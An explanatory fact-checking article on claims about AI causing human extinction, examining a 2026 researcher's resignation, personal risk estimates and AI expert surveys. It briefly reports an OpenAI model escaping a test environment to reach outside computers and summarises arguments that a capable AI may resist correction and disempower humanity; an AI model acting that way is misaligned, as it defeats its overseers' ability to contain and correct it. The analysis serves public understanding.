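# Checking the facts behind public arguments about AI and human extinction

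## What factual claims do arguments about AI extinction rest on, and how can they be checked?

Philosophers, computer scientists and campaigners have argued for more than a decade over whether artificial intelligence (AI) could cause human extinction. Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* made the case for concern in 2014. In May 2023, hundreds of AI researchers and company leaders signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Others think such warnings are baseless, or harmful in themselves. Both sides cite facts, but readers rarely see where they came from.

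The dispute reached an unusually large audience in September 2026. On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and explained why in a series of posts on X. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the first stage of building a language model. He wrote that both companies were racing to "self-improving superintelligence", meaning AI far more capable than people that keeps improving itself. He said that those who develop the technology "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone before the end of the decade.

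Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct. (Alignment is the work of getting an AI system to pursue the aims its makers intend.) Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) reproduces his post: "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade." Hubinger also wrote that Anthropic did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence, and that "the risk from present models is low". Gaydio, a British radio station, included that last qualifier, but many other outlets left it out.

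The figure spread quickly. GDN Online reported it in Bahrain, Outlook India's *AI Could 'Kill All Humans'?* reported it in India, and ZMINA's *Anthropic researcher puts risk of AI wiping out humanity at over 10%* (2026) relayed the BBC's account in Ukraine. Darren Jones, a former British Treasury minister, cited Hubinger in a letter calling for a new treaty on AI. Lichtenberg's *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (2026) reported that Coxon's post drew more than 100 million views within days, compared with 6.1 million for Jan Leike's similar resignation from OpenAI in 2024. Lichtenberg cautioned against reading much into this, citing what the scholars Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein call "availability cascades", in which a claim comes to seem plausible because people keep hearing it. True warnings can spread this way as easily as false ones, so the size of the audience isn't evidence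 for or against the claim.

### Extinction and existential catastrophe

Extinction means the death of every human being. Existential catastrophe also includes any permanent, severe loss of humanity's prospects or power, such as a collapse from which civilization never recovers. People in the debate switch between the two, often within a sentence. Hubinger wrote about "all humans". His colleague Samuel Marks wrote of "human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)", as quoted in Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). Jason Wolfe of OpenAI said the same night that he did not know his probabilities for literal extinction, though he could see several ways for AI to go badly.

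Human extinction is one kind of existential catastrophe, so a person's probability for existential catastrophe must be at least as high as their probability for extinction. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has given a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly". That is compatible with an extinction estimate of 25% or of 2%. Both the broader estimate and the extinction estimate could be called p(doom), which is a person's own estimate of the probability that AI causes a catastrophe. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) says some people use the term to mean literal extinction, while others include a loss of human control over society.

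Scholars have not settled the vocabulary either. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) treats literal extinction and permanent disempowerment as two distinct outcomes among the possible existential endpoints. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) found that both critics and proponents of the risk used "catastrophic", "extreme" and "existential" interchangeably. They proposed reserving "existential risk" mainly for extinction because most of the public debate is about extinction. Their proposal is tidy, but it fits badly with speakers like Marks, who deliberately include the wider outcome.

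### The two arguments

The usual argument for alarm goes like this:

1. Companies will soon build AI systems more capable than people.
2. Nobody can reliably control what such systems aim at.
3. Systems that capable, with aims that conflict with ours, could disempower humanity or kill everyone.
4. Competition means that development will not stop by itself.
5. So AI could cause human extinction, and somebody has to act to prevent it.

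For the first step, *The Problem*, an introduction from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), starts from the leading companies' stated goal of building AI that can do anything a human can do. Swoboda and colleagues lay out the reasoning behind the second and third. It is hard to specify what we want. King Midas asked for everything he touched to turn to gold, and his food turned to gold too. A system can better achieve whatever final goal it has if it stays switched on, acquires resources and keeps its goals unchanged, so it may resist people who discover a mistake and try to correct it. If it has by then improved itself far beyond human ability, those people may lose. Coxon's complaint centred on the fourth step. According to The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (2026), he thinks researchers see the hazards and carry on because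 they believe a competitor will move faster if they stop.

Versions of the argument differ in how much a reader has to accept. *High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research* needs only a 1% chance of superintelligence within five years, plus the claim that nobody can be confident humanity would long survive it. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, requires much more. A review in Lawfare judged the book's thesis unproven because it depends on how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what happens before anyone builds the first superhuman system.

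The usual sceptical argument has this form:

1. The probabilities that people attach to AI extinction have no scientific basis.
2. AI progress has limits that keep such systems out of reach.
3. Most experts worry about other things.
4. Talk of extinction distracts from the harm AI is doing now.
5. So warnings of extinction should not guide the public or governments, who should deal with present harms.

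Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, calls Hubinger's figure "a hunch with a percent sign". The science writer Ball (2026), in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, thinks it was "plucked out of thin air", and says the alarm may give cover to fraud, deepfakes and the violation of artists' copyright. The second premise comes from the computer scientist Newport, who says in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay* that he does not believe agents built on language models can become superintelligent on their own, because their abilities are "jagged and limited". He still wants the companies to stop work on long-running, unsupervised agents equipped for hacking, which he expects to do serious harm even without superintelligence.

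An argument is valid if its conclusion follows from its premises, and sound if it is valid and its premises are true. Checking facts can show that an argument is unsound, but it can't make an invalid argument valid. Step 3 of the argument for alarm claims only that capable systems *could* kill everyone, so the argument can conclude only that extinction is possible. To conclude that its probability is more than 10%, a speaker would also have to say how likely each step is. The sceptical argument ends in advice, and any forecast of safety in it has to rest on the second premise, that limits on AI progress keep such systems out of reach. The first premise, that nobody can measure the probability of extinction, doesn't show that the probability is low.

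Swoboda and colleagues put the fourth sceptical premise through this test. In their reconstruction, talk of existential risk has certain effects, including more hype and investment in AI; if it has those effects, it distracts from present harms; therefore, it distracts from present harms. The argument is valid, but the claim that such talk increases investment has not been established. Funding for generative AI did grow nearly eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but they found no evidence that talk of extinction caused the growth, and the release of ChatGPT explains it more simply.

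In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2025) used language models to break down the arguments that guests on the Lex Fridman podcast made about AI risk. For 76% of the conclusions, the supporting argument included at least one premise that the speaker never stated. The researchers then paired optimistic and pessimistic arguments about existential risk and looked for the root of each contradiction. Claims about cause and effect accounted for 40.1% of the roots and forecasts for 25.7%. Claims about present and past facts accounted for 19.0%, half of what their share of the premises would predict.

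So a perfect fact-check would leave most of that disagreement unresolved, but it would still be useful. Koçak and colleagues compared the two sides' premises with each other but did not test them against evidence, and two podcast guests can agree on something false. Forecasts and causal claims also depend on facts. For instance, a forecast of superintelligence within five years usually starts from a measured rate of progress.

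### Five kinds of fact

Measurements come from counting or testing something. Shendruk supports her case about present harms with the AI Incident Database, which lists more than 1,600 incidents. She notes that the total is imprecise because people submit incidents by hand. Survey results depend on who answered and how the question was worded. The best-known example is the claim that half of AI researchers see a 10% chance of extinction. Hubinger's figure is a personal probability, that is, how strongly one person believes something. The Next Web correctly described it as neither a company forecast nor a measurement.

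Precedents are earlier cases that a speaker uses as a guide to AI. In the interview that Koçak and colleagues analysed, the AI scientist Yann LeCun argued that countermeasures have followed technological breakthroughs throughout history. The weakest part of a precedent is usually the claim that the cases are alike, which can be wrong even when the historical facts are right. Anecdotes describe single events. When CNN asked Coxon how extinction might come about, he pointed to an OpenAI model that had broken out of a test environment that summer and reached outside computers. Ball draws the opposite lesson from the same event, because the engineers had turned safeguards off and left a route to the internet open.

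### Checking a claim

The same four steps work for all five kinds of claim. Following them in order saves effort because the first step alone settles many claims.

1. **Find the exact wording and who said it.** Axios opened its report by saying that three Anthropic researchers had warned AI "could destroy humans this decade". Coxon did set that deadline. Hubinger's "next decade" runs to September 2036. Axios printed the posts underneath, so a patient reader could see the difference.

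2. **Trace it to the primary source, the document in which the figure, result or event first appeared.** Fifty articles about one post on X amount to one source. Going back to it also clears up small conflicts. The Next Web dates Hubinger's reply to the day after Coxon's resignation, and Fox Business' *Anthropic researcher says AI has over 10% chance to 'kill all humans'* dates it to the Tuesday itself. In Zeteo's copies the two posts are 83 minutes apart, both just after midnight on 9 September. Since Coxon wrote on the Tuesday that he had resigned "today", that clock was evidently running ahead of American time.

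3. **Compare the event, the population, the denominator and the date.** Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI, wrote that if humanity loses control of superintelligence "most people could die". Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*, counts him among the pioneers of the headline, but most people is a different event from all people. As for population, Coxon wrote about "the people building AI", and Zeteo found nine researchers and executives, Coxon included, who had spoken up. Nine volunteers show that the belief exists and leave open how common it is. The denominator is whatever a number is a share of, or a count of. Lichtenberg turned Coxon's 100 million views into "over 100 million accounts on X", though one account can view a post several times.

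4. **Ask what the source supports.** The cognitive scientist Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, does this well. He accepts Coxon's thread as testimony about what people at OpenAI and Anthropic think, because Coxon worked there. He does not accept it as evidence that they are right about extinction, which would take expertise well beyond building models.

The result of a check is one of five verdicts. The reporting on Coxon and Hubinger supplies an example of each.

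- *Accurate*: the source supports the claim as worded. "The head of alignment science at Anthropic personally puts the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade above 10%" passes.
- *Accurate but out of date*: the claim was right when somebody first made it, and later figures have replaced it. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) gave Coxon's post over 115 million views on 9 September. A day later Fortune (2026) gave it over 150 million.
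- *Misleading as worded*: a real source exists, but the wording invites a conclusion that the source does not support. The Fox Business headline, in which AI "has" a chance of over 10%, omits "I personally think", and a reader could take the number for a research finding.
- *Unsupported*: nobody has produced the evidence the claim would need, though it may be true. Marks wrote that in general "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are", and cited no survey or count. The suggestion by the computer scientist Wendy Hall, in PinkNews' *More than 10% chance AI could kill all humans* (2026), that some of the messaging could be "PR and marketing" is in the same position. Coxon told Axios that he left two months before his equity would have vested, which counts against a financial motive in his case and leaves the companies' motives open.
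- *False*: the source, or other good evidence, contradicts the claim. Briefly News' *Shut It Down* called Hubinger a former Anthropic employee when he still worked there. Shendruk quoted his post correctly and then, a few lines later, restated it as a greater than 10% chance "that AI will destroy us by 2030".

Shendruk's mistake about the date does not weaken her argument. She objects that no data support the number, and that objection is just as strong or weak if the deadline is 2036. The date is not a load-bearing premise, meaning one without which the conclusion no longer follows or loses most of its support.

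## Do half of AI researchers give a 10% chance of extinction?

The claim that half of AI researchers see at least a 10% chance of AI causing human extinction is probably the most widely repeated statistic in this debate. It comes from a survey that AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, ran in the summer of 2022. The survey did find a number close to this one, but almost all of the claim's other wording needs correcting.

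### From a talk to a survey

Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin of the Center for Humane Technology, a campaign group, did the most to spread the claim. In March 2023 they released a recording of a talk they had given to heads of institutions and media organisations in three American cities. The first takeaway on the talk's web page, the Center for Humane Technology's *The AI Dilemma* (2023), is that half of AI researchers put the risk of human extinction from people's "inability to control AI" at 10% or more.

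A month later, the physicist Max Tegmark repeated it in TIME. Tegmark (2023), in *The 'Don't Look Up' Thinking That Could Doom Us With AI*, imagined half of all astronomers giving an asteroid at least a 10% chance of wiping us out, and wrote that "half of AI researchers" thought the same of AI. Later in the article, he wrote "half of all AI researchers". Both times he linked to the page where AI Impacts had posted its results.

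For its *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), AI Impacts randomly selected half of the people who had published in 2021 at NeurIPS or ICML, two major machine-learning conferences. It emailed about 4,271 people and got 738 replies, some of them partial, for a response rate of 17%.

One question asked respondents to assume that machines will some day do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and then to divide 100% among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The median (middle) answer for the worst outcome was 5%. The mean (average) was higher, at 14%, because a minority gave very high numbers. About 48% of respondents gave the worst outcome at least 10%, and 25% gave it zero.

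Extinction was only an example in that question. Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, wrote that the levels of badness had seemed ambiguous to her in retrospect, so she added two new questions and gave each to a different random group (announcement reposted by Stein-Perlman, 2022, as *2022 AI expert survey results*). One asked how likely it was that "future AI advances" would wipe out humanity or take away its power in a comparably lasting and serious way. The median of its 149 answers was 5%. The other replaced "future AI advances" with "human inability to control future advanced AI systems", and the median of its 162 answers was 10%.

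Two survey results could be the source of the "half". The Center for Humane Technology's wording matches the question about control, where the median answer was 10%, so at least half of the 162 people answered 10% or more. The other result is the 48% on the broad question, which is close to half but concerns "extremely bad" outcomes. Tegmark's wording is about AI causing extinction in general. The median on the question closest to that was 5%, so fewer than half can have answered 10% or more.

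### The larger survey of 2023

AI Impacts repeated the survey in October 2023 with authors from six publication venues instead of two. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reported the results in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* (JAIR) in October 2025. The team found email addresses for 20,066 authors, and 18,459 of the addresses worked. They offered each person $50 to complete a questionnaire that took about 16 minutes, and 2,778 people responded, or 15% of those with working addresses. This time nearly all respondents got one of three extinction questions as well as the broad one. The third version, which was new, added "within the next 100 years" to the end of the general question.

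The table combines the published paper with the summary in AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023).

| Outcome | Answers in 2022 | Median in 2022 | Answers in 2023 | Median in 2023 | Mean in 2023 | Share giving at least 10% in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Extremely bad" long-run impact, such as extinction | 559 | 5% | 2,704 | 5% | 9% | 38% |
| AI advances cause extinction or severe disempowerment | 149 | 5% | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
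| Failure to control AI causes extinction or severe disempowerment | 162 | 10% | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| AI advances cause extinction or severe disempowerment within 100 years | not asked | not asked | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |

On the broad question, the share of researchers who gave at least a 10% chance fell from 48% to 38% in fourteen months. The same group has therefore replaced the 48% with a lower figure, based on nearly five times as many answers. The median is still 5%, as it was in the first survey in 2016.

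In one place, Grace and colleagues write that between 41% and 51% of respondents gave a "greater than 10%" chance of extinction or disempowerment. That can't be right for the control question, because if 51% of people had answered above 10%, the median would have been above 10% too. The correct phrase is "at least 10%", which they use elsewhere. The difference matters because many people answer in round numbers such as 10%.

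In the table, the median for losing control of AI is twice as high as the median for AI catastrophe of any kind, even though losing control is only one kind and so can't be more probable. The round numbers make this difference look larger than it is, because a small shift in answers can move the median from 5% to 10%. 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to losing control, against 47% for any catastrophe. In 2022 Grace suspected that the difference was due to chance, since different people had answered the two questions and the middle of the distribution was close to the gap between 5% and 10%. The difference remained in 2023 with four to nine times as many answers, so chance alone is a less convincing explanation. AI Impacts had also suggested that a more specific story can feel more likely than a general one.

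### Small subsamples and unfinished surveys

The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell fact-checked the claim in 2023 and noted that only "81 people" had put the probability at 10% or higher. Techdirt's *Like The Social Dilemma Did, The AI Dilemma Seeks To Mislead You* quoted her and objected to presenting 81 people, some of them students, as half of a field with hundreds of thousands of members. In *No, 50% of AI researchers don't believe there is a 10% risk*, the Swedish writer Sundin calculated a response rate of 4% from the 162 answers to the control question and the 4,271 people contacted. He also asked whether it was serious of campaigners to choose the question with the higher median when there were two similar ones.

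On 31 October 2025 Grace published a long reply to such criticisms in AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods. She explains that the subsamples are small because the software shows most questions to only a random fraction of the participants, which keeps the questionnaire short. On average a random fraction of a group holds the same opinions as the whole group, so showing a question to fewer people makes the answer noisier but doesn't bias it.

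She is right about this, and Sundin's 4% is misleading because it counts people who never saw the question as if they had declined to answer it. But the small sample did make the results noisy. With 162 answers, a result of 50% has a margin of error of about eight percentage points either way, not counting any bias in who replied. The 2023 survey largely resolves the concern about noise, since it found the same two medians with 1,321 and 661 respondents.

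Techdirt also thought it no coincidence that the survey had not appeared in a peer-reviewed journal. It had not at the time, but the JAIR paper has since reported the 2022 results together with those of 2023.

Another suspicion is that people who found the questions silly quit halfway, leaving a more worried group to finish. Grace replies that 95% of those who answered anything in 2023 reached the end. She adds that the median would still be 5% even if the missing 5% were the least worried people and another 5%, again the least worried, had skipped the extinction question.

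Few people dropped out of the 2023 survey, but that doesn't defend the claim that Harris and Tegmark spread, which rests on the 2022 survey. According to the JAIR paper, only 536 of the 738 respondents (73%) finished that one. The broad question got 559 answers, and 48% of those, or roughly 268 people, gave a chance of 10% or more. If the 179 respondents who didn't answer would all have said less than 10%, the share among all respondents would drop to 36%. If they would all have said 10% or more, it would rise to 61%. Nothing suggests that either extreme is true.

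### The people who never replied

Five out of six people on the mailing list didn't answer at all. If they hold different views from those who did, the survey gives a wrong picture of the whole group, an error known as non-response bias. Simple arithmetic shows how wrong it could be in principle. In 2022, 17% of those contacted replied and 48% of the answers were 10% or more. Write *u* for the unknown share of the silent 83% who would have given such an answer. Then:

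share of everyone contacted = 0.17 × 48% + 0.83 × *u*

If none of the researchers who didn't respond would have given a 10% or higher chance of extinction, the overall share who would is about 8%. If all of them would have, it is about 91%. The range is slightly wider, from 6% to 93%, if the calculation uses the 559 people who answered the question instead of all 738 respondents. The survey alone can't show where in that range the true share lies. Anyone who says "half of AI researchers" is assuming, usually without noticing, that those who didn't respond think like those who did.

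A bigger survey hardly narrows the range, because the width depends on the response rate and not on the number of replies. Almost five times as many people answered the broad question in 2023, but the same calculation still gives about 6% to 91%. Grace defends the 15% response rate as normal for a survey of this size, and a similar survey from University College London in 2025 got only 4%. AI Impacts therefore did about as well as anyone does, but narrowing the range would take evidence about the people who didn't reply.

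Her team collected some. For the 2023 survey they looked up 369 people who had replied and 589 who hadn't, and compared them on public information:

- People working in industry were only 61% as common among those who replied as among those who didn't. The median answer on extinction was 5% both in industry and in universities.
- Researchers with more than 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to reply as the average person on the list. Those who did reply were about as worried as everyone else: 59% of them gave an extremely bad outcome at least 5%, against 58% of all participants.
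- Women replied less often than men and tended to expect less extreme outcomes in both directions, but they made up only about a tenth of the group.
- People in Asia also replied less often. Participants who had taken their first degree there gave a higher median for extinction or disempowerment, 10% against 5% for Europe and North America, so their absence probably pulls the overall result down.

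Senior researchers' answers are less reassuring by another measure. Among people with 20 years or more in their field, 48% gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome. The gap by seniority is modest, but it is in the direction critics expect.

None of this can show whether people stayed away because of what they think about AI risk, though some did. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, said in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that he read the questions and declined. Margaret Mitchell of the AI company Hugging Face ignored the invitation, as she does most email from strangers, and suspected that the survey attracts junior people and "people who are keen to have their voices heard".

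Grace's best answer is to the objection that people already worried about AI skewed the results. The invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", and only 10% of participants said that the social impact of smarter-than-human machines had been a particular interest of theirs. She also looked separately at those who had thought about it "a little" or "very little", which meant at most that it had come up in conversation a few times. Their median for extinction or disempowerment was 5%, the same as for all participants, while those who had thought about it a lot had a median of 9%. The overall median of 5% was therefore not the result of an influx of committed worriers.

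This is a good argument against one kind of bias, but it applies less to the opposite kind, in which sceptics see who is asking and delete the email. The invitation included the organisers' names and links to past surveys, and 492 people opened the 2023 survey and left without answering anything. Grace mentions a tiny informal poll suggesting that perhaps 10% of non-respondents stay away for reasons related to their opinions, though she doubts the share is that high. If that 10% all put the chance of an extremely bad outcome below 5%, and the other non-respondents resembled the participants, about 53% of everyone contacted would still say 5% or more, and the median would not change. The share saying at least 10% would fall from 38% to about 35%.

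The median for the whole group would be below 5% if fewer than about 49% of the researchers who didn't reply would have said 5% or more, compared with 58% of those who did. That isn't a huge difference, so the 5% median is only plausible for the wider group.

The evidence for 2022 is even weaker. In August of that year, a reader asked whether the logo of MIRI, an institute known for warning about AI, had attracted people who were already worried. Stein-Perlman answered that he had no data and couldn't think of a good way to measure it. Grace has since said that in 2022 she sent invitations with different combinations of logos, some including MIRI's and some with no logo, and that each version had a response rate of 8% to 9% before reminders. She adds that this was not a careful experiment.

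### Framing and vague outcomes

Dietterich objected mainly to the questions. He said that many came "from the AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective" and that some required respondents to assume machines will eventually outdo humans at everything, which not every researcher accepts. The machine-learning researcher Tim van Erven regretted taking part because the questions about extinction didn't specify how it might happen. Scientific American also reported unease about money from effective altruism, a philanthropic movement in which many people worry about AI.

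The assumption that Dietterich disliked is in the broad question, which produced the 48% figure, but not in the three questions about extinction or disempowerment. If it were inflating the results, we would expect the broad question to produce the highest numbers, but in 2023 it produced the lowest. The survey could still have framing effects, which are changes in answers caused by a change in wording. The broad question had people divide 100% among five outcomes, most of them not terrible, which may lead them to give the terrible one a smaller number than if they were asked about it alone.

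Grace told the magazine that someone ought to find out whether most researchers think existential risk is a concern, though not at the expense of everything else. In her later AI Impacts FAQ, she adds that half of the participants had to rate everyday risks such as misinformation and inequality before the survey mentioned extinction, even as an example. On funding, she finds it odd to suppose that her team would spend some $100,000 on payments to reduce bias if it wanted to please donors who favor bias. Her argument is about motive, but the data are public, so readers who distrust the motive can check the numbers.

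She also concedes that researchers' predictions are inconsistent, and that they differ so widely that most of them must be far off. Participants in 2023 gave machines an even chance of doing every *task* better than people by 2047, and of being able to do every *occupation* better by 2116. These milestones are nearly the same, yet the answers are 69 years apart. Researchers whose answers depend this much on wording haven't measured the probability of extinction. (Elsewhere, members of the public gave vastly lower risks when asked for odds as "1 in X".) Grace gives a more modest reason for asking researchers, which is that people used to say nobody working in AI was worried, and the surveys show that this is untrue.

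Grace's most important concession is that shortening the results to "risk of extinction" can mislead, because the survey's wording joins extinction with disempowerment. AI Impacts chose that wording to cover everything that would effectively be the end of humanity. As a result, she writes, "it isn't clear how much probability participants place on literal extinction", and there is some evidence that the share is low. Some participants wrote in about other dangers, and in her experience AI researchers more often worry about things other than everyone dying.

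This weakens the popular claim more than the response rate does. A person who thinks there is a 1% chance that AI kills everyone and a 12% chance that it permanently takes power from us would correctly answer 13%. Campaigners would then count that person among those who give extinction at least a 10% chance. The shares of 41% to 51% are upper limits for extinction among the people who answered, and no survey in the series has a question that would show how much lower the true share is.

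### Misreadings in both directions

Harris and Raskin's version became more exaggerated as people repeated it. Manila Bulletin's *The dark side of AI* attributed it to the "AI researchers they spoke to", as though the two had conducted interviews. The historian Yuval Noah Harari told New York Times readers that over 700 top academics had answered the question, but Sundin noted that this was the number who answered any part of the survey. The aeroplane comparison that went with the claim has a similar flaw. In an NBC interview transcribed in *Video Link*, Raskin asked viewers to imagine boarding a plane that half of the engineers had doubts about. Those engineers would have built that plane, whereas the survey went to people who had published conference papers on all sorts of machine learning, and the question concerned a system that did not exist.

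Lester Holt, who presented that interview, was almost right when he said that "nearly half" of the researchers in a survey saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome like human extinction. *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, the online companion to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, is about as accurate. It gives the 48% figure with the question's wording, but it counts 738 respondents instead of 559 and calls them attendees instead of authors.

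Reports on the 2023 survey mostly made the opposite error, understating the researchers' estimates. Semafor's *Researchers think there's a 5% chance AI could wipe out humanity* said a majority "thought there was a 5% chance", but the majority had said 5% *or more*. IFLScience's *Many artificial intelligence researchers think there's a chance AI could destroy humanity* gave the mean as 5%, but it was 16.2%. Gizmodo's *Researchers Say There's a 5% Chance That AI Will Cause Human Extinction* presented the median of very widely spread estimates as a joint finding.

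Sundin showed how easily the same data can produce a cheerful headline. In 2022, 110 people gave an extremely good outcome a probability of 50% or more, while 50 people gave an extremely bad outcome at least that probability. He mockingly summarized this as "AI researchers: 50 percent chance that AI leads to paradise!" The larger 2023 survey also leaned optimistic, with 68% of participants considering good outcomes more likely than bad. But 48% of those optimists also gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance.

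### The verdict

AI Impacts ran the survey again in 2024. Grace described the results as "coming soon" in October 2025, and that was still the wording on her page in June 2026. The figures from October 2023 are therefore the latest available, and a lot has happened in the field since then.

The claim that half of AI researchers give a 10% chance of extinction is *misleading as worded*. It comes from a real survey, but the participants were not asked about extinction alone, most of those invited did not respond, and the share on the question that produced the 48% has since fallen to 38%. The counterclaim in Sundin's title that half of researchers *don't* believe this is *unsupported*, because the answers of the majority who did not respond could have changed the result either way. IFLScience's statement that the mean estimate was 5% is *false*.

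It would be accurate to say instead that about 15% of the AI researchers invited to take a 2023 survey responded, and that between 38% and 51% of those respondents, depending on the question, gave at least a 10% chance that advanced AI would lead to human extinction or a similarly terrible outcome.

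## What do other surveys of AI experts show?

People who dismiss warnings of extinction cite a misreported statistic, that only 3% of AI researchers worry about existential risk. Intelligibberish's *Only 3% of AI Researchers Worry About the Apocalypse* (2026) is one example. The figure comes from a survey by researchers at University College London (UCL), who believe theirs is the largest survey of AI researchers so far. The 3% was the result for a different question.

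### What the 3% counts

For *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) emailed 99,516 people who had written AI papers posted online since January 2020. The survey was open from 20 June to 22 July 2024. The team analysed 4,260 responses, 3,718 of which answered the open question "What one thing most worries you about AI?" The researchers sorted these answers by hand into about 50 categories. Existential risk came up in 3.4% of the answers (roughly 126), which the paper's text rounds to 3%.

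Since the question asked for one thing, the 3% measures how many people put existential risk first, not how many worry about it. Malicious use was the most common answer, at 10.6%, but that doesn't mean the other 89% of AI researchers are unconcerned about it. The question's format also matters. When respondents to the same survey chose from a list of possible harms, the use of people's data without consent was among their top three, but only 4.0% brought up privacy in the open question.

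The UCL figure is therefore compatible with the AI Impacts surveys, in which 38% to 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to a terrible outcome. A researcher could consistently answer "10%" to AI Impacts and "misinformation" to UCL.

The 3% also depends on how the team divided the answers into categories. A further 4.0% of answers were about alignment and control. Smaller categories covered superintelligent or sentient systems (2.0%), unspecified fears about safety (1.6%) and human disempowerment (1.0%). Adding these figures could count some answers more than once, because one answer could fall into as many as three categories, and the whole table sums to about 137%. Together with the original 3%, these categories would make up between 4% of answers, if they overlapped as much as possible, and 12%, if they didn't overlap.

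Even 12% is well below the nearly 25% who mentioned misuse, overuse or uncritical use. This regrouping doesn't change the UCL team's broader finding that researchers who have to pick one worry usually pick something about how people use AI.

Karanam, a member of the team who did most of the sorting, wrote about it for a general audience in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI? Our survey suggests not*. The title makes a stronger claim than the data allow. In the text, she reports that 3% were *most* worried about the threat, and adds that the figure "doesn't tell the full story" because a larger group raised alignment or control.

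O'Donovan and colleagues go further than their data when they write that researchers tend to view AI as "normal technology" rather than as potential superintelligence. In their survey, 51% of respondents agreed that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people across the board, is inevitable, and only 24% disagreed. (The survey didn't define the term, so people may have had different things in mind.) Only 5% of those who thought AGI inevitable named existential risk or alignment, compared with 1% of those who didn't. Most people who expect AGI named some other worry first, which shows that they have other priorities but not that they think AGI would be an ordinary technology.

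Intelligibberish's article cites a survey that seems at odds with its headline. In the survey, by the researcher Severin Field, 78% of experts agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Field had emailed 1,090 people, mostly people who had written machine-learning papers, and about one in ten replied. It is easy to agree that somebody should be concerned, so 78% probably overstates how many researchers seriously worry about such risks, just as 3% understates it.

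### One survey, three response rates

O'Donovan and colleagues report a response rate of 7.6%, which counts the 7,595 people who started the survey. Only 5,318 people finished it, or 5.3% of those invited, and the analysis uses 4,260 responses, or 4.3%. All three rates are correct, but they count different groups, so critics of the survey can quote the lowest and defenders the highest. The 3,718 people who answered the question about their main worry are 3.7% of those invited.

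AI Impacts got a higher response rate in 2023, but it paid people to take part and UCL didn't. So few people replied to the UCL survey that the share of everyone invited who would name existential risk first could be anywhere from about 0.1% to 96%, though neither extreme is remotely likely. A sceptic who rejects the claim about half of AI researchers because the survey behind it had a low response rate can't consistently rely on the UCL survey, which more than nine out of ten of those invited didn't answer.

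O'Donovan and colleagues acknowledge that people who answer such surveys are unlikely to be perfectly representative. Their list was also broader than AI Impacts' and included scientists who apply AI in other fields and social scientists who study it. Their sample therefore represents people who work with AI better than AI Impacts' does, but is less representative of those who build the most capable systems. More than three-quarters of the respondents worked in universities or research organisations.

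The survey is also more than two years old, and nobody knows what the same people would write today. It closed shortly before the first reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering, became available in September 2024.

The claim that only 3% of AI researchers worry about existential risk is *misleading as worded*. About 3% of the researchers who answered a 2024 survey named existential risk as their biggest worry.

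### Different experts, different questions

Many other surveys have "AI experts" in the headline, but they differ in whom they count as an expert. O'Donovan and colleagues summarise three. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, surveyed 475 members. The communication researchers Luye Bao, Mikhaila Calice and Dominique Brossard surveyed 2,352 AI scientists and grouped them by how they saw risks and benefits. The Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, compared the views of 1,013 AI experts with those of the public.

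The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), an American think tank, surveyed 350 people, and *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI's Future. Here Are the Takeaways* (Brandt and Segal) reports their answers. Field, whose earlier survey produced the 78%, has since interviewed 25 AI researchers about systems that improve their own successors, and describes what he heard in *What to Do When AI Builds Its Own Successor* (2026). In February 2026, the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small gathering for leaders in work on existential risk, polled attendees. In November, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported a new survey of AI researchers.

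| Survey | Who answered | When | Subject | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCL | 4,260 authors of AI papers | June–July 2024 | The one thing that most worries them | 3.4% of 3,718 answers mentioned existential risk |
| AAAI | 475 members | Published 2025 | Whether scaling up current approaches will produce AGI | 76% said "unlikely" or "very unlikely" |
| Bao and colleagues | 2,352 AI scientists | Published 2025 | Perceived risks and benefits | 40.9% saw high risks and high benefits |
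| Pew | 1,013 AI experts | Published 2025 | Effects on society, and regulation | More optimistic than the public; both groups wanted more regulation |
| Summit on Existential Security | 59 attendees | February 2026 | Chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 | Median 25%, mean 34% |
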